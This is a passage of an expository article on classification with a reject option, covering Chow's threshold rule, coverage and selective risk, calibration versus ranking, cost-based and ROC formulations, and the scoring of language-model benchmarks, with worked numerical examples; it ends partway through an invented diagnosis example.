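# Chow's reject option and the risk-coverage trade-off in selective classification

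## What does it mean for a classifier to decline to answer?

Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, is the area of machine learning concerned with classifiers that may return no label for some inputs. An ordinary classifier labels every case, even when it does little better than guess, but one with a reject option labels only the cases where an error is unlikely enough and leaves the rest to someone or something else. The subject goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on automatic character recognition, and he published on it again in 1970. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the newer name, selective classification, and described the central trade-off, which is that a classifier can be more accurate on the cases it answers if it answers fewer of them.

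A classifier declines to answer when it returns no label for a case. This is usually called "rejecting" the case in older papers and "abstaining" in newer ones. A bank's classifier that labels a loan application "will default" has given an answer, even though the bank may then turn the application down. The classifier rejects the application, in this sense, only if it returns no label and leaves the application to a banker.

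*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two broad reasons to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if the classes overlap there (for example, two patients have identical test results but only one is ill), or if the chosen model type is too simple to separate them. More data of the same kind will not help with either problem. A case is novel if it looks unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. Chow's theory is about ambiguity. It assumes the class probabilities are known for every possible input, so novelty cannot arise as a separate problem.

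### Labels, probabilities and losses

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image or a patient's record, and returns one label from a fixed list. Under 0-1 loss, written $\ell(f(x), y)$ where $y$ is the true label, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. This is a simplification, since a missed tumour counts no more than a false alarm, but most of the theory starts from it.

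The posterior probability of a class, $P(y \mid x)$, is the probability that the class is the true one given the input. Suppose that a smudged handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7, and that among all digits that look exactly like it the writer meant a 1 in 70% of cases, a 7 in 25%, and something else in the rest. The largest posterior, or top posterior, is then 0.70. The best possible answer is "1", and it will be wrong 30% of the time however good the machine is. For any classifier that always picks the most probable class,

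$$P(\text{error} \mid x) = 1 - \max_y P(y \mid x).$$

In practice, the true posterior is unknown, so a classifier has to use an estimate or a substitute. A typical neural network ends in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers, one per class, that sum to 1. These numbers need not match the true posterior, though people often treat them as probabilities. The largest is called the softmax response. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used it to decide which answers to keep, and argued that for this purpose it only needs to put the cases in a sensible order.

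### The selective classifier

The softmax response is one example of a confidence score: a number $\kappa(x)$ that ranks cases by how likely the classifier's answer is to be right. To turn a score into a decision one sets a threshold $\tau$, and the machine abstains on every case that scores below it. In symbols, a selection function $g$ takes the value 1 if $\kappa(x) \ge \tau$ and 0 otherwise, and the pair $(f, g)$ is a selective classifier. It returns the label $f(x)$ when $g(x)$ is 1 and no label when $g(x)$ is 0.

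The cases with $g(x) = 1$ are the accepted cases. The others are the deferred cases. (El-Yaniv and Wiener let $g$ take any value between 0 and 1, as a probability of accepting. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, show that an optimal rule needs such coin-tossing at most for cases that lie exactly on the threshold, so it is mostly safe to ignore.)

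Writing a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$ separates prediction from the decision whether to answer. Much of the practical work keeps a trained classifier $f$ fixed and changes only the selection function $g$. This function may use the classifier's output, as the softmax response does, or only the input. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a filter based on the input alone typically catches only novel inputs, because it has no information about where the classifier makes mistakes.

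*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to set the threshold $\tau$ so that a classifier answers a chosen share of cases. If the share is 80%, for example, $\tau$ is the 20th percentile of the scores on a set of held-out examples.

### Coverage and two kinds of risk

Coverage, written $\phi$, is the share of all cases that the machine accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted cases only. With $E$ for the average over the whole population of cases,

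$$\phi = E[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi}.$$

Selective risk has no value when coverage is zero, since there are then no accepted answers to be wrong about. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a companion quantity, generalised risk, which leaves out the division:

$$G = E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)] = \phi R.$$

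Generalised risk is the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. If a classifier accepts 80 cases out of 100 and gets 4 of them wrong, its coverage is 80%, its selective risk is 4/80, or 5%, and its generalised risk is 4/100, or 4%.

Suppose a higher threshold rejects 40 more cases, all of which the machine had right. It now accepts 40 cases and is still wrong on 4, so selective risk has doubled to 10%, while generalised risk is still 4%. A stricter threshold can therefore make the accepted answers less reliable if the score discards cases the machine had right. It can never raise generalised risk, because it can't add errors to the accepted cases.

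Traub and colleagues suggest a use for each measure. The selective risk is useful to a patient whose diagnosis the machine has already accepted, because it is the chance that this diagnosis is wrong. Someone judging the system as a whole needs the generalised risk, which is the chance that any incoming case will end in a "silent" failure, an unflagged wrong answer. Neither measure includes errors made on deferred cases.

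### Calibration and ranking

People ask two different things of a confidence score, and it is easy to run them together. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy: among the cases with a score of 0.8, the machine should be right 80% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the exact condition, which in the notation used here is

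$$P\big(Y = f(X) \mid \kappa(X) = t\big) = t \quad \text{for every confidence level } t.$$

Ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Ideally, every right answer would score above every wrong one, but Geifman and El-Yaniv concede that no one can expect to meet this condition. The smudged digit shows why, since the same image is sometimes a 1 and sometimes a 7 but gets the same score both times. Franc and colleagues instead ask that the score order cases by their probability of error, which is possible at least in principle.

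*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) stresses that a score can be well calibrated without ranking well, and vice versa.

A classifier that is right on 80% of its cases and gives every case a score of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which cases to reject. Any threshold up to 0.80 accepts every case, and any higher threshold accepts none.

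Suppose a score is calibrated and also ranks cases well, and we square it. A case at 0.90 moves to 0.81 and a case at 0.80 moves to 0.64, so the scores no longer match the observed accuracy. The order of the cases is unchanged, however, so a threshold of 0.64 accepts exactly the cases that a threshold of 0.80 accepted before. Rabanser and Papernot use the same argument in reverse to show that repairing a score's calibration, by any method that preserves the order of the cases, doesn't change which cases are accepted at a given coverage and therefore doesn't change the selective risk.

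*Histogram binning*, a common calibration method, provides a less artificial example. It sorts cases into bins by score and replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its bin. In the experiments of *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), a version of this method gave the best calibration overall but usually made the ranking worse, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. The ranking suffers because binning leaves only about ten distinct scores, so cases that used to differ slightly now tie and no threshold can separate them.

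A calibrated score can still differ from the true posterior, because calibration only concerns the average over all cases with the same score. Suppose that half the cases scored at 0.80 are right with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.65. The average is 0.80, so the calibration is perfect, but with a better score the classifier could have accepted the safer half and deferred the rest. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) starts from the problem that predictions with the same nominal confidence after calibration may still differ in their risk of error, so reordering them can help. The true posterior avoids this problem because it is defined for each input rather than for a group of inputs with the same score.

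Jaeger and colleagues argue that for a plain cut-off, a reject option only needs scores that rank cases well by how likely they are to be wrong. One can use labelled validation data to find the cut-off that removes 20% of cases or leaves at most 5% errors, then apply it to new cases without reading the scores as probabilities. That seems right, provided the new cases resemble the validation data. Calibration matters when the number itself is used, as when a doctor reads "0.8" on a screen or a rule like Chow's compares the probability of error directly with a cost.

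### The five-band example

These quantities are easy to compute for an invented set of 1,000 cases, divided into five bands of 200. Cases within a band are indistinguishable, and the classifier has the same chance of being right on each. That chance falls from one band to the next.

| Band | Cases | Probability that the machine is right | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.99 | 2 |
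| B | 200 | 0.95 | 10 |
| C | 200 | 0.85 | 30 |
| D | 200 | 0.70 | 60 |
| E | 200 | 0.55 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.808 | 192 |

A classifier that answers every case will make 192 errors on average, an error rate of 19.2%. The table gives the exact posterior probabilities of the most likely class, so a score equal to them is calibrated and ranks the cases as well as any score could. Real scores are less well calibrated and rank cases less accurately.

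### Where the deferred cases go

When a classifier abstains, the case remains undecided. In the most familiar arrangement, a person takes over: a banker looks at the loan application, or a driver takes control from the automatic system. The case may instead go to a further test. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, describes rejection as suspending the decision and calling for another test. Pugnana and colleagues mention passing the case to a more complex model, possibly one that uses information too expensive to collect for everybody, and *Learning To Help* (2024) studies how to train such a helper when the first machine is an older device. Finally, the case may never be decided. El-Yaniv and Wiener have in mind applications where partial coverage is acceptable. For example, a program that sorts holiday photographs can leave a few unsorted without much harm.

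These destinations differ in price and in how often they get the answer right. The theory first treats them all alike, by charging a fixed rejection cost $d$ for each deferred case, on the scale where an error costs 1 and a correct answer 0. If $d = 0.1$, ten abstentions cost as much as one error. The average cost per case is then

$$\phi R + d\,(1 - \phi),$$

that is, the generalised risk plus $d$ times the share of cases deferred. Tortorella, who lets different errors have different costs, still holds the cost of rejection constant and explains it as the price of a new classification by another system. In his experiments on diabetes diagnosis that price was 12.5 units throughout, while the cost of missing a diabetic patient ranged from 50 units to 400. Of seven combinations of costs, only the three with the most expensive errors made rejection worthwhile.

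Some later work does not use $d$. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) point out in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that selective classification assumes no downstream expert and limits how often the machine may abstain, whereas the older framework penalized each abstention. The calculation therefore leaves out what happens to deferred cases.

Chow's rule takes a fixed cost of declining as given, which is convenient and sometimes accurate. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, prove that nothing is lost by fixing the cost when whoever takes over has the same loss on every case, as an infallible expert would. They also observe that decision-makers generally don't have the same loss on every case. A doctor, for example, may be less accurate than the machine on the cases it hands over. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*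 (2023) likewise objects that a constant cost leaves out relevant information about the deferral.

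## When should a classifier abstain if the probabilities are known?

Chow was working at the Burroughs Corporation in 1957 on how a machine should read the numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. A read head turns each printed character into an electrical signal, which the machine samples at several points. With perfect printing and noiseless circuits, the samples would match a known character exactly, but smudges and noise distort them, so some signals could have come from more than one character. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, asked what the machine should do with such signals if its designer knows how often each character occurs and how likely each character is to produce any given signal. From these, the designer can calculate the posterior probability of each character for any signal.

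One safeguard that Chow mentions is to reject a signal if the machine's second-highest output is more than some fixed fraction of its highest, where the machine has one output per character. This rule is sensible but not optimal in general. Suppose that the outputs are true posteriors and the fraction is 0.4. The machine rejects a signal with posteriors 0.70 and 0.30, since 0.30 is 43% of 0.70. It accepts a signal with one posterior of 0.50 and five of 0.10, since 0.10 is only 20% of 0.50, even though it would misread half of such signals and only 30% of the first kind.

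Chow looked for a better rule in two ways. In the first, the designer assigns a cost to every possible outcome and looks for the rule with the lowest expected cost. Different misreadings may have different costs. For example, Chow suggests that reading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a 9. In the second, the designer instead fixes the share of characters that the machine rejects and looks for the rule with the fewest errors at that rejection rate. If all errors are equally bad, both approaches lead to the same kind of rule.

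### From costs to a threshold

Let a correct answer cost $W_c$, an error $W_e$ and an abstention $W_r$, with $W_c < W_r < W_e$. If the machine answers with class $k$, its expected cost on input $x$ is

$$P(k \mid x)\,W_c + \big(1 - P(k \mid x)\big)\,W_e.$$

Because an error costs more than a correct answer, this is lowest for the most probable class. So if the machine answers at all, it should give that class. Write $m$ for the top posterior. Abstaining costs $W_r$ whatever the true class is, so it is the cheaper choice when

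$$m W_c + (1-m) W_e > W_r.$$

Solving for $m$ gives Chow's rule, which is to abstain when

$$m < \frac{W_e - W_r}{W_e - W_c} = 1 - t, \qquad t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}.$$

Each decision affects only the cost of its own case, so minimising the expected cost of each case also minimises the average. The threshold $t$ is the highest probability of error at which answering is still worthwhile. With $W_c = 0$ and $W_e = 1$, $t$ equals the rejection cost $d$.

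In the five-band example, a rejection cost of $d = 0.2$ means that the machine should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right, so it should defer bands D and E. Deferring the 200 cases in either band costs 200 × 0.2 = 40, while answering them would produce 60 errors in band D and 90 in band E. Deferring band C would also cost 40, but answering it produces only 30 errors, so the machine should answer. It therefore makes 2 + 10 + 30 = 42 errors on the cases it accepts, and the 400 it defers add 80, which reduces the total cost from 192 to 122.

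If the penalty $t$ for abstaining is high enough relative to a penalty of 1 for an error, the classifier should never abstain. The posteriors of $K$ classes sum to 1, so the largest is at least $1/K$. When $t$ is above $1 - 1/K$, the cut-off $1 - t$ is below $1/K$ and no case can fall under it. Abstaining can therefore reduce the expected penalty only when $t$ is below 0.5 with two classes, or below 0.9 with ten, as in digit recognition. Many later papers assume that $t$ is below 0.5 regardless of the number of classes. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, explain that this suits applications that aim to avoid harmful errors, since the classifier then rejects any case it has less than an even chance of getting right.

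The second formulation uses a permitted rejection rate instead of costs. Suppose a rule rejects the permitted share of cases but accepts some with a top posterior of 0.6 while rejecting others with 0.9. Rejecting one of the 0.6 cases and accepting one of the 0.9 cases instead leaves the rejection rate unchanged and reduces the expected number of errors by 0.3. Such swaps are possible until no rejected case has a higher top posterior than any accepted case, so the best rule is again a cut-off on the top posterior, set by the permitted rejection rate. Chow proved this and showed that the cut-off plays the same role as $(W_e - W_r)/(W_e - W_c)$ in the cost formulation.

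### How errors fall as rejections rise

Chow returned to the subject thirteen years later, by then at IBM. A designer choosing a threshold wants to know how many errors each further rejection will remove, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, found a simple answer. Let $\rho(t)$ be the rejection rate at threshold $t$, which is 1 minus the coverage, and let $G(t)$ be the generalised risk, which Chow calls the error rate. (He writes them $R$ and $E$, letters that already have other meanings here.) Then

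$$G(t) = -\int_0^t s \, d\rho(s).$$

At a threshold of zero, the classifier accepts only cases on which it cannot be wrong. As the threshold rises past $s$, it begins to accept the cases whose probability of error is $s$. These make up a share $-d\rho(s)$ of all cases, with a minus sign because the rejection rate is falling, so they add $-s\,d\rho(s)$ to the error rate. The integral adds up these contributions.

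When the cases are grouped into bands, the integral becomes a sum. At a threshold of 0.2, the machine classifies three bands, each containing a fifth of the cases, with error probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.15. The sum is 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.042, which matches the 42 errors in 1,000 cases counted above.

Where the rejection rate changes smoothly with the threshold, it follows that

$$\frac{dG}{d\rho} = -t.$$

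On a plot of errors against rejections, the slope at any point is minus the threshold used there. At $t = 0.2$, rejecting ten more cases removes about two errors and discards about eight correct answers. The curve is steepest where the classifier rejects almost nothing, and flattens as rejections increase. A designer who wants to eliminate the last few errors must therefore reject many correct answers. Chow remarks that this agrees with practical experience.

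Two bounds follow from similar reasoning. No accepted case has a probability of error above $t$, so the selective risk cannot exceed $t$. It is usually well below $t$; in the five-band example, it is 7% at $t = 0.2$. Every rejected case would have been wrong with probability greater than $t$, so the rejection rate is at most the error rate without rejection divided by $t$. Hellman and Raviv (1970) derived this second bound in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, with $t$ defined the other way round. A classifier with a 1% error rate when it answers everything will reject at most 5% of cases at $t = 0.2$. For weaker classifiers, the bound is too loose to be much use. In the five-band example, it allows a rejection rate of 96%, while the true rate is 40%.

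### Two normal classes

Chow's main example has a continuous input. Suppose two classes are equally likely, and a single measurement $x$ is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean +1 for the positive class or −1 for the negative class. The ratio of the positive density to the negative density at $x$ is $e^{2x}$, so the posterior of the positive class is $1/(1 + e^{-2x})$. This reaches 0.8 when $e^{2x} = 4$, or $x \approx 0.693$. With $t = 0.2$, the classifier predicts "positive" above 0.693 and "negative" below −0.693, and abstains in between.

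By symmetry it is enough to follow the positive class. The machine mislabels one of its members if $x$ falls below −0.693, which is 1.693 standard deviations below the class mean. The probability of that is $\Phi(-1.693)$, or about 4.5%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability of landing in the middle zone is $\Phi(-0.307) - \Phi(-1.693)$, about 33%. Without rejection the error rate would be $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%. The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

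| Threshold $t$ | Rejected | Accepted and wrong, share of all cases | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.3 | 20.5% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.2 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 67.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

Rejecting the first 20.5% of cases removes about 8 percentage points of error. Lowering the threshold $t$ from 0.1 to 0.05 rejects another 15% of cases and removes only about 1 point. Even at $t = 0.2$, the classifier would have been right on roughly two thirds of the cases it rejects. The rule is still correct to reject them, because a case with a 34% chance of error has an expected loss of 0.34 if answered and 0.2 if rejected, and nobody can tell in advance which of the rejected answers were correct.

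The curve need not be smooth. Chow also considers two equally likely classes with flat distributions, one spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 0.5 to 2.5. Outside the overlap, the class is certain. Within it, the first class is always twice as likely as the second, so the probability of error is exactly one third everywhere. The overlap holds 3/8 of all cases. A threshold below one third rejects all of them and leaves no errors, while a higher one accepts all of them and leaves an error rate of 1/8. No threshold gives a result in between, so to reject a quarter of all cases, the classifier would have to choose at random which overlapping cases to reject.

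### Estimating the error rate without labels

The integral for $G(t)$ contains only the rejection rate, so if the posteriors are right, the designer can compute the error rate from unlabelled cases. To do this, the designer runs the machine on these cases, notes the rejection rate at each threshold, and evaluates the integral. When the machine rejects nothing, this amounts to averaging $1 - m$ over the cases. Counting errors directly would require finding the true label of every accepted case, which Chow describes as extremely costly and time-consuming for large test sets.

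Ashok Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both of Chow's papers and some work that followed them up. This includes Fukunaga and Kessell's *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions* (1972), which shows that the estimate without labels is more precise than a count of errors on the same number of cases. This is because it averages each case's exact probability of error, whereas a count reduces each case to 0 or 1. If the error rate without rejection is $G_0$ and there are $K$ classes, each case contributes a variance of $G_0(1 - G_0)$ to the count and at most $G_0(1 - G_0) - G_0/K$ to the average. For two classes and an error rate of 10%, these are 0.09 and 0.04, so the estimate without labels needs fewer than half as many cases for the same precision.

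All of this assumes that the posteriors are correct, which is a strong assumption. When Fukunaga and Kessell estimated the class distributions from samples, the error estimate made without labels fell far below the classifier's actual error. An overconfident classifier rejects too few cases, so the integral gives too low an estimate of its error. Chow conceded in 1957 that a realistic description of the noise is usually hard to obtain.

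As a partial check, he suggested comparing the observed curve of errors against rejections with the curve the model predicts. Fukunaga and Kessell developed versions of this check as formal statistical tests that need only unlabelled cases. These tests can expose a bad model, but a bad model can also pass them. If the names of the two normal classes above were swapped, for instance, every prediction about unlabelled cases would stay the same, but nearly all the machine's confident answers would be wrong. Ruling that out requires at least some labelled cases.

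### Unequal errors and the ROC curve

A single threshold is enough only if all errors cost the same. In medicine they seldom do. Let $p$ be the posterior probability that a patient is ill, and let a missed illness cost $C_{FN}$, a false alarm $C_{FP}$, an abstention $C_R$ and a correct answer nothing. Answering "healthy" then has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$, and answering "ill" costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Comparing each with $C_R$ gives two thresholds:

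- answer "healthy" if $p < C_R / C_{FN}$;
- answer "ill" if $p > 1 - C_R / C_{FP}$;
- abstain in between.

The thresholds leave a range for abstention only if $C_R/C_{FN} + C_R/C_{FP} < 1$. With $C_{FN} = 10$ for a missed illness, $C_{FP} = 1$ for a false alarm and $C_R = 0.5$ for an abstention, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.5. The classifier then predicts "healthy" if the probability of illness is below 0.05, predicts "ill" if it is above 0.5, and abstains in between.

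When both kinds of error cost 1, the thresholds are $d$ and $1 - d$, which is Chow's rule again. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule then uses little of the posterior. With $d = 0.2$, the decision depends only on whether $p$ is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. They therefore build the rule from ordinary classifiers that give no probabilities. Two classes need two such classifiers, one trained with costs that put its boundary at $p = 0.2$ and one with its boundary at 0.8, and the machine abstains where they disagree.

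Tortorella uses the ROC curve instead. Suppose the classifier gives each patient a score, and everyone above some threshold counts as ill. The ROC curve plots the share of ill patients above the threshold against the share of healthy patients above it, as the threshold varies. To add a reject option, Tortorella sets two thresholds, and the classifier abstains on scores between them. The expected benefit splits into one part that depends only on the lower threshold and another that depends only on the upper one, so the two thresholds can be chosen separately.

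On the ROC plot, all points of equal benefit lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the costs and on how common the illness is. The best threshold is where the highest such line touches the curve or, if the curve has dents, its convex hull (the outline of a string stretched over it). The lower and upper thresholds have their own slopes, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and abstention is worthwhile only if $m_1 < m_2$. Otherwise the thresholds would coincide or cross, leaving no scores on which to abstain.

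In the diabetes experiment, the gap between the thresholds widened as the costs of errors rose. With a missed case at 100 units and a false alarm at 50, the slopes were 0.80 and 1.12, and the machine abstained only on scores from 0.20 to 0.25. With costs of 400 and 200, the slopes were 0.18 and 5.60, and it abstained on scores from 0.10 to 0.90, which included 70% of the diabetic patients in the test set and 57% of the healthy ones. The reject option raised the average benefit from 9.2 to 16.1 units in the first setting and from −40.0 to −26.1 in the second. These figures are rough because only about 150 patients in total were available for drawing the curve and testing the rule.

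Santos-Pereira and Pires (2005), in *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves*, connected Tortorella's method with a generalised form of Chow's rule through the slope of the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold slightly past a score $s$ raises the true positive rate in proportion to the density of ill patients at $s$, and the false positive rate in proportion to the density of healthy patients, so the slope there is the ratio of the two densities. Multiplying the slope by the ratio of ill to healthy patients in the population gives the odds of illness at that score. A condition on the slope is therefore a condition on a posterior probability, and Tortorella's two tangents serve the same purpose as the two thresholds on $p$. However, this posterior is conditional on the score alone, so the ROC method can't recover any information in the patient's record that the score discards.

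### Fixing a cost, a risk or a coverage

Many users cannot specify a rejection cost. A hospital may find it hard to express an hour of a radiologist's time as a fraction of a missed tumour, but it may know that it will tolerate 5% errors among the accepted cases, or that its staff can read only 30% of the scans. In the first case it would maximize coverage while keeping selective risk at or below 5%, and in the second it would minimize selective risk while keeping coverage at or above 70%.

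Franc and colleagues prove that these two problems and Chow's have solutions of the same form. Their proof has two stages. The first shows that the ordinary optimal classifier, the one that would be best if it had to answer everything, is still the best choice of $f$ in all three problems. (Its answers on rejected cases can be anything, because nobody uses them.) The second finds the best selection function for that classifier. Let $r(x)$ be the expected loss from answering on input $x$, which under 0-1 loss is $1 - m$. An optimal selection function is

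$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x) < \alpha \\ \nu & \text{if } r(x) = \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } r(x) > \alpha, \end{cases}$$

where $\nu$ is the probability of accepting a case that lies exactly on the boundary. The result holds for other losses too, such as one that charges more for a rating that is three stars off than for one that is one star off. The second stage also works for a classifier that isn't optimal, provided $r(x)$ is that classifier's own expected loss.

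The three problems differ in how they determine $\alpha$ and $\nu$. With a fixed cost, $\alpha$ equals the cost and $\nu$ can be anything, since accepting a boundary case and rejecting it have the same expected loss. With a fixed coverage, the classifier accepts cases in order of increasing risk until it reaches the required share. With a limit on selective risk, it accepts cases in the same order but stops when the average risk of the accepted cases reaches the limit.

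The five bands show why $\nu$ is sometimes needed. Suppose the required coverage is 70%. Bands A, B and C make up 60% of the cases, so the machine has to accept half of band D, and since those cases are indistinguishable, it must choose among them at random. Now suppose that selective risk may be at most 10%. Accepting A, B and C gives 7%, so the machine can also accept 45% of band D, or 90 cases, which reaches the limit with 69 expected errors in 690 answers. This problem would not arise with the two normal classes, because the risk varies continuously.

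A 10% limit on selective risk is thus very different from a rejection cost of 0.1. The limit allows the classifier to answer cases in band D, which have a 30% chance of being wrong, because the easy cases in bands A and B bring the average down. With a cost of 0.1, it would reject both band D and band C, where the chance of error is 15%. A cost of 0.3 would give the same threshold as the 10% limit. An earlier paper by Franc and Prusa, *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, gives an explicit formula for converting a risk limit into the equivalent cost.

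The conversion depends on the mix of cases. If band A disappeared from the population, bands B and C alone would have a selective risk of exactly 10%, and the machine would have to reject every case in band D. The patients in band D would be the same, but there would be fewer easy cases to offset them. Under a fixed cost, the decision on each patient doesn't depend on the other patients. This seems a good reason to state a cost when possible, even if people usually ask for a guaranteed limit on risk.

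Thresholds are also easier to compute when abstaining has a set cost. *On the Use of ROC Analysis for the Optimization of Abstaining Classifiers* treats all three problems for classifiers described by an ROC curve, and finds that the cost version uses only the slopes of the curve, while the other two are less straightforward. Charoenphakdee and colleagues write that Chow's rule is not necessarily optimal under a risk limit. This is compatible with the equivalence result, since a risk limit may require a particular $\nu$ at the boundary, and its threshold can't be found without knowing the mix of cases.

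### Scoring language models

The same calculation applies to tests for language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that these models produce plausible falsehoods partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Under ordinary grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. In Chow's terms, an abstention is penalized as much as an error, so $t = 1$, and a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining, however unsure it is. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, MATH and SWE-bench.

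Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring of the tests that already dominate the leaderboards, because they doubt that adding separate tests for hallucination would be enough. Let $\tau$ be the confidence above which the tester wants an answer (their paper calls it $t$). A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses $\tau/(1-\tau)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to gain

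$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

by answering, which is positive exactly when $p > \tau$. For $\tau = 0.5$ the penalty is 1 point, for 0.75 it is 3, and for 0.9 it is 9. With a penalty of 3, a guess with a 30% chance of being right loses 1.8 points on average, whereas under ordinary grading it gains 0.3. Putting these scores into Chow's formula as costs gives a rejection threshold of $1 - \tau$, so this is his rule with the costs chosen to produce a desired cut-off. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, presents such scoring as a way to get models to express uncertainty when they should.

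The penalty makes it worthwhile to abstain when $p$ is below $\tau$, but a model can act on this only if it can roughly estimate $p$. The uncertainty that models express unprompted is a poor guide. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so discarding every hedged answer would still leave many errors. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. However, the models faced no penalty for guessing, so the result doesn't show how well they could judge their own confidence if a test rewarded it.

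## What happens to the rule when the probabilities must be learned?

Chow's rule assumes the posterior probabilities are known, but a designer usually has to estimate them from labelled examples. The simplest approach is to fit a model that outputs probabilities and treat its estimates as true. The resulting plug-in rule abstains when the estimated top posterior $\hat m(x)$ is less than $1 - d$.

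### Errors near the threshold

The plug-in rule can make the right decision even when its probability estimates are quite bad. In the five-band example with $d = 0.2$, the cut-off is 0.8. If the model estimates band B at 0.85 when the true value is 0.95, the machine still answers, as it should. If the model estimates band C at 0.79 when the true value is 0.85, the error is smaller, but the machine wrongly defers. Deferring these 200 cases gives a loss of 40, whereas answering them would give 30 expected errors, so the wrong decision adds 0.05 to the loss per case.

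That 0.05 is also the distance from band C's true posterior to the cut-off. Answering has an expected loss of $1 - m$ and abstaining has a loss of $d$, so the wrong choice adds $|m - (1-d)|$ to the expected loss. An estimate on the wrong side of the cut-off must be off by at least this much. So as long as the model picks the right class, the added loss on a case is never larger than the error in the estimate, and for most cases it is zero.

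Herbei and Wegkamp analysed the plug-in rule for two classes in *Classification with Reject Option* (2006). Their result, as summarised by Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, is that the speed at which the rule approaches the optimum depends on the accuracy of the estimates and on how often the true posterior $p(x)$ of the positive class falls near $d$ or $1-d$. A *margin condition* expresses the second part. For some constants $C$ and $\gamma > 0$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

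$$P\big(|p(X) - d| \le \varepsilon\big) \le C\varepsilon^\gamma, \qquad P\big(|p(X) - (1-d)| \le \varepsilon\big) \le C\varepsilon^\gamma.$$

Suppose every estimated probability is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The learned rule can then differ from the optimal rule only on cases whose true probability is within $\varepsilon$ of a cut-off. These cases make up at most $2C\varepsilon^\gamma$ of the population, and a wrong decision on one adds at most $\varepsilon$ to its expected loss, so the learned rule's expected loss exceeds the optimal rule's by at most $2C\varepsilon^{1+\gamma}$. For Chow's two normal classes, $\gamma = 1$, so halving $\varepsilon$ divides this bound by four. In the five-band example, no case lies within 0.05 of the cut-off, so estimates with errors below 0.05 give the optimal rule.

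### One threshold per class

More data will not always make the estimates accurate, for example if the model has the wrong form. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, considered what to do when the estimates stay wrong. In their example, the model overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of the other in the region where two normally distributed classes overlap. A single threshold then accepts too many cases of the first class and rejects too many of the second, and moving it to correct one of these errors makes the other worse.

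A small invented case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model learned to diagnose an illness from hospital records in which the odds of illness were 2.5 times those among the patients it now sees. If the illness looks the same in both places, the model's odds of illness are 2.5 times too high for every patient. Take four groups of 100 patients:

| Group | Model's answer | True probability that the answer is right | Model's estimate |
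|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ill | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 2 | ill | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 3 | healthy | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 4 | healthy | 0.75 | 0.55 |

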